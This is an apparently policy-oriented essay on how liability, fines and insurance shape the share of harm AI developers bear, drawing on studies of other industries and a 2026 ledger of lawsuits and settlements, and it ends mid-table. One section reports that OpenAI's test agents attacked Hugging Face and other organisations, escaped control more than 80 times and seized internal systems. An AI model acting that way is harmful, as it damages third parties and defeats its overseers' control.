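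The size of the effect is doubtful because of how Akey and Appel measured pollution. About 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every figure before taking logs. On that scale, an increase from zero to 100 pounds counts more than six times as much as an increase from 10,000 to 20,000. The 5–9% is a percentage of the average logarithm, so total pounds of pollution could have risen by a very different amount.

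Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, warn that estimates of this type have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong sign. *Non-robustness in log-like specifications* (2026) re-analyses published results that use such methods and finds that modest changes affect whether 14–37% of the main estimates are statistically significant. Akey and Appel did get similar results when they added 1,000 instead of one, and when they looked only at plants that were already polluting the ground. The direction of their estimate is therefore more believable than the percentage.

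### When aircraft makers stopped being liable

The owner of a small plane can do a lot to prevent a crash. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old, leaving owners and pilots with more of the cost of an accident. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that age limit to estimate that ending manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

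A change in liability normally affects both how firms design a product and how people use it. But Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), by Tabarrok, points out that these planes had left the factory decades earlier, so any change had to come from the people flying them. Owners retired old planes, and pilots made fewer night flights, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) reports that Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the fall in accidents to modest changes in how much people flew and what kinds of flights they made.

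This makes it hard to interpret the 13.6% as a gain in safety, because a pilot who skips a trip avoids the risk of a crash but also loses the value of the trip. The result also doesn't show how manufacturers would design new planes without liability for them, because the law left manufacturers liable for each plane's first 18 years. It does support the prediction of De Chiara and colleagues that users take less care when they can make the producer pay.

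Before 1994, liability may also have caused accidents by discouraging pilots from buying new aircraft. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this pushed up prices and cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes or built their own, and the ageing of the fleet alone raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. The weakest step in this argument is attributing the collapse in sales to liability, since recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s would also have put people off buying planes. But if liability caused even half of the collapse, making manufacturers bear a larger share of the harm led to more harm overall.

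### Dividing liability between doctors and hospitals

When a birth goes wrong, the family may sue both the doctor and the hospital. Joint and several liability lets the family collect the whole award from the hospital, which usually has more money. In the 1980s and 1990s, many American states limited this "deep pockets" rule so that each defendant owed only its own share of the award. Many also capped damages for pain and suffering. Supporters of both reforms hoped to discourage defensive medicine, treatment that protects the doctor from lawsuits more than it helps the patient.

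*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) compared millions of births from 1989 to 2001 in states with and without each of two reforms, limits on the deep pockets rule and caps on damages. Limiting the rule reduced both caesarean sections and complications of labour. Caps on damages increased caesareans and, in some versions of the analysis, complications.

The two reforms had opposite effects because doctors have more to lose from an unnecessary operation when they can no longer rely on the hospital to pay, and less to lose under a cap. The effects were weaker in high-risk births, according to Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008). That fits the explanation, since doctors have less choice about how to handle those births.

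One objection is that families more often sue because a caesarean came too late than because it was unnecessary. If so, doctors with more to lose should operate more. States also chose when to pass these laws, sometimes during an insurance crisis that could have affected medical practice directly. And since malpractice premiums depend little on a doctor's own record, doctors may have been responding to the time and embarrassment of a lawsuit more than to the money.

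The deep pockets rule could likewise give a clinic less reason to check a medical chatbot's advice if patients could collect the whole award from the developer.

### Suppliers, lawsuits and new inventions

In 1990 the jaw implant maker Vitek went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and could afford to pay. Other suppliers saw that a small sale of raw material could lead to a huge lawsuit.

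After this rise in suppliers' risk, inventors patented far fewer medical implants than trends in other medical technology would have predicted. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found no significant change in patents on the polymers themselves. Implants were a small part of the polymer business, so suppliers could stop selling to implant makers with little effect on their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if their materials met the contract's specifications and they had not been negligent (MD+DI, *Good News About Biomaterials, But*, 1998).

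Patent counts are weak evidence of whether patients gained or lost. Some of the implants that were never developed might have saved lives, and others might have failed like Vitek's. The scandal could also have frightened patients and investors away from implants regardless of the law.

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a more limited effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) found that the lawsuits reduced the number of new devices of the type involved, but not of other types, and that firms patented as much as before. The lawsuits also seem to have led firms to develop safer devices. People tend to sue over products that are already in trouble, which could explain the drop in new devices, but Galasso and Luo got similar results when they looked at changes in regulation that made lawsuits more or less likely regardless of how a product was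 doing.

### Do dominant airlines cause less delay?

Economic models predict that a firm with a large market share will give more weight to losses that fall on its whole industry. Airports are a good place to test this because delays can be measured. Suppose one more departure at a busy hour delays 40 other flights by a minute each. An airline with 75% of the flights bears 30 of those minutes, while one with 5% bears two. The large airline should therefore be more reluctant to add the flight. Jan Brueckner made this argument in 2002, as Bilotkach and Lakew (2019) explain.

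The following year, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai found that delays were indeed shorter at airports where fewer airlines controlled the traffic. But delays were longer at hubs, where an airline brings in many flights at once so passengers can change planes, and this effect was larger. Most of the extra delay fell on the hub airline's own flights. The airline apparently thought the connections were worth the wait, so long delays at a hub don't prove that it ignored them.

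Ater (2010) found that where the hub airline operated more of the flights in these bursts of traffic, it spread them over a longer period and delays were shorter, as expected from Brueckner's argument.

Joseph Daniel reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1995 study of Minneapolis–St. Paul airport, he argued that if the dominant airline gave up flights at busy times, competitors would take the space. The airline would lose passengers and still face delays. Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, then estimated minute-by-minute delays at 27 major US airports. They compared the actual schedules with those airlines would choose if they did or didn't consider delays to their own flights. At most airports, they rejected the hypothesis that dominant airlines took their own delays into account.

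Each side's evidence has a weakness. Airports dominated by one airline may differ from others in their runways, weather or passengers, and Daniel and Harback's result depends on their model of the queue being right. Bilotkach and Lakew call the question unresolved but think the evidence somewhat favours Brueckner.

The effect of market share is hard to find even at airports, where airlines see the cost of delays every day, so it would be unwise to assume a strong effect in AI. An AI developer would have to act on the small chance of a public backlash that might come years later. The problem that Daniel saw in Minneapolis could also be worse in AI, because when a leading developer holds back a risky product, a rival may launch something similar within months.

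### What carries over to AI developers

Most of these industries were mature, and for an oil producer or a chemical plant, the cost of precautions is mostly labour and equipment. An AI developer racing its rivals also loses time. Suppose a test programme costs $100 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm. Raising φ from 10% to 30% increases the developer's saving from $50 million to $150 million, so it now runs the tests. If the delay also means losing $100 million of profit to rivals, the tests cost $200 million in total, and the developer skips them until φ reaches 40%. The same rise in φ might therefore change a chemical company's conduct but not an AI developer's.

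Growth has mixed effects on how careful a developer is. The prospect of large future profits gives it a reason to be careful, but Akey and Appel found that pollution increased most where the parent company was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. A start-up that is short of money and pays its managers in stock options fits that description.

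In Texas, business moved from small producers to larger ones with better records, and the oil was the same whoever pumped it. AI models, however, differ from one developer to another. If liability drove small developers out, their customers would move to larger companies, which may test more thoroughly but whose models may also be more useful to a criminal. Some customers might instead download a model and run it themselves, much as pilots turned to homebuilt planes. The company that released the model may then be unable to monitor or stop misuse.

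The aircraft result applies mainly to harm that users can foresee and would suffer themselves. A pilot knows that a crash could be fatal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not realize that the answer could be dangerous, and a fraudster has no reason to be careful on behalf of the victims. Reducing the developer's liability for fraud would therefore not produce the caution that Helland and Tabarrok found among pilots.

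AI developers resemble DuPont when they sell cheap access to firms in risky fields. If a hospital software company pays a developer $50,000 a year and the developer faces a 1% chance of a $10 million judgment, the expected damages are $100,000. The developer could raise its price, ask the customer to cover the damages, or refuse to sell for medical use. Refusing would reduce the harm from bad medical advice, but patients would lose any benefit from the software.

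Oil producers also knew what to do once they had a reason to act, because plugging a well is a familiar job. An AI developer that had to pay for more of the harm from misuse would first have to find out which safeguards work, so its spending could rise years before the harm fell.

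## What AI developers have paid and what the law can make them pay

AI developers have paid the most where the law sets a payment for each violation, because victims then don't have to prove what they lost. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion under a copyright law of this kind, and Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition. Most claims over deaths and injuries are still in court, and the payments so far have been smaller or secret.

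### The ledger so far

| Date | Developer | Harm or alleged harm | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta | Scanning Texans' faces without consent | $1.4 billion over five years | Settled |
| 2024 | Cruise | Pedestrian injured by a robotaxi | $2 million in federal fines, plus a private settlement | Settled |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Pirated books | $1.5 billion | Approved, last instalment due |
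| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google | Suicide and other harm to teenagers | Undisclosed | Settled |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Breaches of Italian privacy rules | €15 million | Fined, but OpenAI announced an appeal |
| August 2025 | Tesla | Death and injury in a crash | $243 million | Jury verdict, but Tesla announced an appeal |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI | Deaths, injuries and psychological harm | Not yet decided | Over 50 private lawsuits pending |
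| June to October 2026 | OpenAI | Deceptive safety claims, harm to children | Not yet decided | Nine state lawsuits pending |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattacks by its agents | $2,500 per violation, plus profits | California lawsuit pending |

Two of these developers make cars that drive themselves to some degree. In the Tesla case, a driver using Autopilot crashed in Florida in 2019, killing one person and injuring another. Six years later, a jury valued the harm at $129 million, put a third of the blame on Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages. If the verdict stands, Tesla would owe about $243 million, almost twice the value of the harm.

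In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit her. Federal regulators fined Cruise for how it reported the crash, and the company reportedly settled with the woman for $8–12 million. California also suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It blamed costs and competition, so the accident doesn't explain the whole loss, but the lost business probably cost far more than the fines and the settlement.

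The ledger also leaves out harm for which victims sue the deployer. Axios reports that patients have sued health insurers, alleging that AI systems wrongly denied them care. Any compensation would come from the insurers first.

### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its AI model, Claude, on books. But the judge found that the company had violated authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The $1.5 billion settlement therefore pays for how Anthropic obtained books, not for anything Claude says or does. Authors keep any claims they have over Claude's output.

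The Anthropic settlement approved in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) pays about $3,100 for each of 482,460 works, before costs. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), some estimates put average participation in class actions below 10%. In the hospital studies, only 1.5–2.5% of negligently injured patients made a claim.

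The authors had unusual advantages. The court had a list of the pirated works, the administrator sent notices to potential owners of 99.5% of them, and claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights to a book. Few victims of an AI system will appear on such a list. The claim rate didn't affect Anthropic's cost, because the fund was a fixed sum and none of it goes back to the company.

The 482,460 works are only about 7% of the 7 million files. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others lacked a standard book number or timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Several Italian publishers asked the court to expand the list, and the judge refused. Owners of works left off the list can still sue, but without timely registration they generally can't collect the fixed damages that made the main case valuable. They would have to prove their actual loss, which might be the price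 of one book.

Whether $3,100 is a large or small share of the harm depends on what Anthropic took from the author:

- If the author lost one sale of a $30 book, Anthropic paid about 100 times the harm.
- If the author lost a licence fee, the payment may be less than the harm. HarperCollins offered $5,000 per title in a 2024 deal with an AI company, and $3,100 is 62% of that.

The judge's ruling on training supports the first measure, since a developer that buys a book doesn't need a licence to train on it. Even spread over all 7 million files, the $1.5 billion comes to about $214 per file, seven times the price of a $30 book. Developers now have a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them.

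The sum could have been far higher, because the notice to authors gave a damages range of $200 to $150,000 per work, or up to about $72 billion for the whole list. Owners of 1,802 works left the settlement to keep their right to sue. They could win at most about $270 million. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that some copyright owners outside the settlement have already filed their own cases.

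Anthropic was to pay the *Bartz v Anthropic* settlement in instalments through September 2027 (Pawlak, 2026). Its public share sale made the last $450 million due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first payments to authors, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November 2026. Two pending appeals challenge only the fees of the authors' lawyers (Mealey's, *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic*, 2026). Those fees come out of the settlement fund, so the appeals can't change what Anthropic owes. If insurers paid any of the settlement, Anthropic's own cost would be lower.

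Other developers face similar claims. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers suing OpenAI say the case involves 10.8 million works, and that they were waiting for a ruling at the start of November. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion if every work qualified, but it would owe nothing if the court found its copying lawful. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports three more cases against the companies behind the AI model Grok.

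### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

The first prominent lawsuits over harm from chatbots ended in private settlements. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). ABC 17 News reports that the agreement also covered Character.AI's two founders and that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The founders had once worked at Google and had since returned there (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

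Without the amounts, nobody outside the cases can calculate what share of the harm the companies paid. American regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. If a family received $3 million, the companies would have borne 23% of the harm on that measure, plus their legal costs. That figure would leave out the harm to families who never suspected a chatbot or never sued.

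OpenAI had more than 20 lawsuits pending in June 2026, according to Stan. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by early September more than 50 lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, injury or death. Most of them concern one attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in February 2026. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. The rise in lawsuits therefore doesn't show that harmful incidents increased at the same rate.

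The plaintiffs say that OpenAI encouraged the killer and failed to warn the police. Months before the attack, OpenAI had noticed her violent conversations and considered telling the police, but it closed her account instead, and she opened another. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it does in the Florida State University case, that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. A developer that monitors conversations also collects evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so it may prefer to monitor less unless courts also treat a failure to monitor as careless.

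State governments have brought a second group of cases. Stan reports that Florida sued in June, seeking penalties that could reach billions of dollars and asking the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A judgment against Altman would affect the person making decisions as well as the shareholders. On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states filed in separate courts but share lawyers, and that their complaints have long passages in common.

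The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. They cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

A penalty for deceptive claims is less closely connected to safety than damages for an injury, because a company can avoid the penalty by promising less instead of making the product safer. Laws that require developers to publish their safety plans limit how little they can promise.

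No final judgment against OpenAI in these injury cases was known by early December 2026, but investors may already have allowed for some losses. If 50 plaintiffs each had a 30% chance of winning $5 million, for example, OpenAI's expected damages would be $75 million.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

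*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations besides Hugging Face that its agents entered their systems, and that the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The complaint also lists incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, the agents gained control of important systems at OpenAI. OpenAI pays the full cost of repairing its own systems, but the other organisations may have to cover their own costs. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total.

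The harm outside OpenAI was third-party harm. The agents attacked during testing, before any customer had bought the models.

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI at the end of September. The group says responding to the incident took time and money, but it is asking for an order to stop such practices, not damages, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

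California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation. The state calls this a public nuisance and a violation of its Unfair Competition Law. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

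OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, that may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal, but American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that an industry's normal precautions can be inadequate.

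Lotz reports that a law California passed in 2025 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or couldn't have foreseen the harm.

As in the Meta cases, the size of any penalty depends on what counts as a violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control is one violation, 80 of them come to $200,000 per defendant. If the court counts each Californian whom OpenAI misled about safety, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion. California courts have generally limited repayment under this law to money the defendant received from the victims, which could exclude what Hugging Face spent on cleanup.

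A court order could cost OpenAI more than the $200,000 penalty. In September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further. If a pause would cost OpenAI $500 million in profit and the company sees a 2% chance that a court will order one, the expected cost is $10 million, fifty times the penalty.

### Why low payments don't prove a low share

Developers pay for harm years after it happens, and the use of AI has been growing fast, so dividing payments to date by harm to date understates the share they eventually pay. Suppose a developer's systems did $100 million of harm in 2023 and the amount doubled each year through 2026, for a total of $1.5 billion. If the developer pays for 20% of each year's harm three years later, by the end of 2026 it has paid only $20 million, for the harm done in 2023. That is 1.3% of the total harm, although the developer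 will eventually pay for 20%.

A three-year delay is realistic. Malpractice claims took five years on average, and the Tesla verdict came six years after the crash. Even Anthropic's settlement, which avoided a trial, took more than two years from the first complaint to the first scheduled payments.

Early cases can also overstate the share of harm that developers bear. Lawyers tend to start with sympathetic clients and good evidence, and a company may pay extra to avoid an unfavourable precedent, so the five Character.AI settlements might be more generous than later ones. A better estimate would compare all the harm from a single year, including harm for which nobody sued, with what developers had paid for it by the time the last claim closed. It will be several years before anyone can make such an estimate for today's AI systems.

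### Harms that lead to no claim

Waiting longer won't help when victims never make a claim. Imagine that fraudsters use an AI tool to imitate the voices of people's grandchildren, and 1,000 victims each lose $9,000. At every step towards compensation, some of them drop out:

1. Some 300 victims report the fraud. The rest are embarrassed or think the police won't help.
2. Investigators discover which voice tool the fraudsters used in 15 of those cases.
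3. Three of the 15 victims find a lawyer willing to sue the tool's developer over $9,000.
4. One wins, and the developer pays $9,000.

These numbers are invented to illustrate how the losses compound. The victims lost $9 million in all, and the damages the developer pays cover 0.1% of that. Doubling the victims' chance of winning in court would raise the share to only 0.2%.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is at the other extreme. The killer's name was public, the press reported on her use of ChatGPT, and the injuries were severe. The attack killed or wounded 35 people and led to 37 lawsuits. Survivors without physical injuries may have brought some of them. So a developer could expect to face claims after almost every such attack but almost no voice scams, even if the scams do more harm in total.

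Some costs also fall on people whom no AI system has attacked. California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If 100,000 companies each spend $5,000 on extra security after reading about what happened at Hugging Face, the total is $500 million. Each company would struggle to recover its $5,000 in court, because the agents never touched its systems.

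### How large a fine can be

Fines don't depend on victims making a claim, so they could raise φ where lawsuits fail. The maximum fines vary widely, and the table shows them for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $3.5 billion |
| EU AI Act, duties of general-purpose model developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
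| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |

The uses of AI that the EU bans include manipulating people into seriously harming themselves or others. The second row, which matters more to most developers, covers fines for breaching duties such as testing the most powerful models for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

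SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A $1 million fine for one violation is 0.1% of that $1 billion, and at that rate the fines for 100 violations would be 10%.

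The maximum also says little about what a developer expects to pay:

expected fine = likely size of the fine × chance of having to pay it

Suppose a developer breaks a rule under the EU AI Act. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion, but the developer expects to be fined $150 million if regulators act and thinks there is a 4% chance that they will, so the expected fine is $6 million. If the violation is likely to do $200 million of harm, the fine adds three percentage points to φ. A safety measure that lowers the chance of a fine to 1% would reduce the expected fine by $4.5 million, so the developer would spend at most that much on the measure if its only reason were to avoid the fine.

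Whether a developer pays a fine depends partly on whether the regulator can collect it. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. A large developer with European customers can't ignore a fine so easily, because it would risk losing access to the market.

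Most of these fines apply whether or not the violation hurts anyone. A developer can owe $1 million under SB 53 for forgetting to report an incident that injured nobody. It would owe nothing under that law for a $1 billion disaster it caused while following every rule. Victims could still sue under ordinary liability law, and the state could use older statutes, as California did over Hugging Face. SB 53's fines therefore give developers a reason to follow the rules, but almost none to prevent harm the rules don't cover.

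### Easier proof under European law

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the old rules, it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software and AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them online, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

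Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The directive makes both easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely to be right.

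Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice to take two medicines together and suffers kidney damage. Under the old rules he might have needed an expert to explain why the model gave that answer, whereas now he could ask for the developer's test results. If the results showed that the model often missed dangerous combinations, the court could presume that the defect caused the injury unless the developer proved otherwise.

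American courts can sometimes reach a similar result without a special law. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the software.

The directive leaves out a lot of the harm that AI systems cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so victims of the voice scam would get nothing. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face and the travel agency whose chatbot gave bad advice. A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence.

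Better proof helps only victims who make a claim. If 2.5% of victims claim and their chance of success doubles from 30% to 60%, damages rise from 0.75% of the harm to 1.5%, assuming that claimants have typical losses and those who win recover everything. φ could rise more if the better odds lead lawyers to look for more clients. Contracts, including a developer's terms of service, can't remove victims' rights under the directive.

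### Bills that would change the developer's share

Lawmakers in the United States have proposed both more and less liability for AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. It would give plaintiffs in every state a similar claim and settle whether an AI system is a product. Like the European directive, it would be most useful to people who already know that AI injured them.

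The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems on behalf of clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. The professional would bear more of the loss. This fits De Chiara and colleagues' finding that users should be liable where their checking is critical. The Act would work badly for errors that a professional can't detect, because the developer would have less reason to fix them and nobody else could.

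An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for the largest disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company's limited assets already reduce the share of a catastrophe's harm that it bears, and under the bill a developer that met the reporting requirement and was merely careless would pay no damages. The public would get the safety reports in return, but these prevent harm only if someone uses them to make the model safer.

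Congress is also divided over whether technology companies owe their users a "duty of care". Axios reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care when they design features that keep children online, while the KIDS Act, which the House has passed, would not. A duty of care would give plaintiffs a clearer basis for a negligence claim, although they would still have to show what reasonable care meant for a new kind of product.

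### The cost of following the rules

A developer also spends money to prevent harm when it complies with a safety law. That spending isn't part of φ, which measures what the developer loses from harm that does happen.

Suppose a developer's system does $50 million of expected harm a year and the developer bears 10% of it, or $5 million. A new law requires $20 million of testing, which prevents $30 million of harm. The developer would not have paid for the tests voluntarily, because they save it only $3 million. The developer bears $2 million of the remaining $20 million of harm, so φ is still 10%. Adding the $20 million for testing to the $2 million would put the share at 110%, as if the developer were paying for more than all the harm.

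The law has made the system much safer without changing the developer's share of the harm. This depends on the required tests being useful and on the developer running them. If the law instead made the developer spend $20 million on paperwork that didn't change the model, the harm would stay at $50 million.

Whether a developer complies also depends on the fine for breaking the law. A developer that saves $20 million by skipping the tests, and whose expected damages rise by only $3 million, saves money by breaking the law unless the expected fine is at least $17 million. With a maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove at least 17 violations, even if punishment were certain. The developer might comply anyway to protect its reputation, keep government customers or avoid a court order.

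## Insurance, company assets and very large losses

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to the victims of accidents and other civil wrongs. For many companies, then, the premium is the main cost of harming others, and its effect on φ depends on how the insurer sets it.

### How a premium changes the share

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, for which it would owe full damages. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A safety measure would halve the chance of the accident, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. The developer's insurer charges $1.20 for every dollar it expects to pay out, and the extra 20 cents covers the insurer's costs and profit.

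| The developer's position | Expected yearly cost without the measure | Expected yearly cost with it | Saving as a share of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, enough money to pay | $10 million | $5 million | 100% |
| No insurance, assets of $300 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | 30% |
| Full insurance, premium follows the risk | $12 million | $6 million | 120% |
| Full insurance, flat premium | $12 million | $12 million | 0% |
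| Flat premium, developer pays the first $200 million | $11.6 million | $10.6 million | 20% |

If the developer has only $300 million, insurance priced according to its own risk raises its marginal share from 30% to 120%. It then pays every year for the risk of a disaster whose full cost it couldn't cover. A flat premium leaves it no incentive to reduce the risk. The developer still wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because the $12 million premium is four times what it would expect to lose without insurance.

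Real premiums usually fall in between. If the insurer can see only half the improvement, it might cut the premium by $3 million, which makes the marginal share 60%. Insurers can also inspect a company, require particular precautions, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. They can do little about deliberate harm, because nobody can buy insurance for an attack they intend to commit.

Customers eventually pay for insurance premiums through higher prices. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety is worth.

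Policies also have limits, which are the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions, which are kinds of loss it doesn't cover. If a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer may pay $5 million in total, not $5 million for each lawsuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, categories that include many of the AI disasters experts worry about.

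A rich developer has to pay for whatever its insurance policy leaves out, so exclusions can make it more careful. If a poor developer has the same policy, its victims bear most of the excluded loss.

### The insurance market in 2026

In 2026 insurers moved to take AI out of ordinary business policies, while a smaller group sold cover made specially for it. Three standard exclusions come from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording for American insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes when generative AI causes the harm:

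- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

A garden centre's chatbot might tell a customer to mix two weedkillers, producing fumes that put the customer in hospital, and also accuse a rival shop of fraud. Under the first exclusion, the garden centre would have no cover for either. Under the second, the insurer would still pay for the injury but not for the libel.

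Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers are increasingly filing with state regulators to use these exclusions. She expects many insurers to adopt them soon. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the number of filings doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

The garden centre is a deployer, and its lack of cover may make a claim against the developer more likely. If neither the shop nor its insurer can pay the hospital bill, the customer has more reason to sue the company that built the model.

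Many policies still don't mention AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "silent-AI exposure". If a fake video of a company's chief executive tricks an accountant into sending money to a thief, an ordinary crime policy might pay, because it covers fraud without specifying the tools used. Courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that in 2025 insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen up to then. The new exclusions will reduce that cover wherever insurers adopt them.

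Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including 14 products that cover AI explicitly. Insurers have specialized:

| Insurer or seller | Main emphasis of its AI cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than promised, or gets worse over time |
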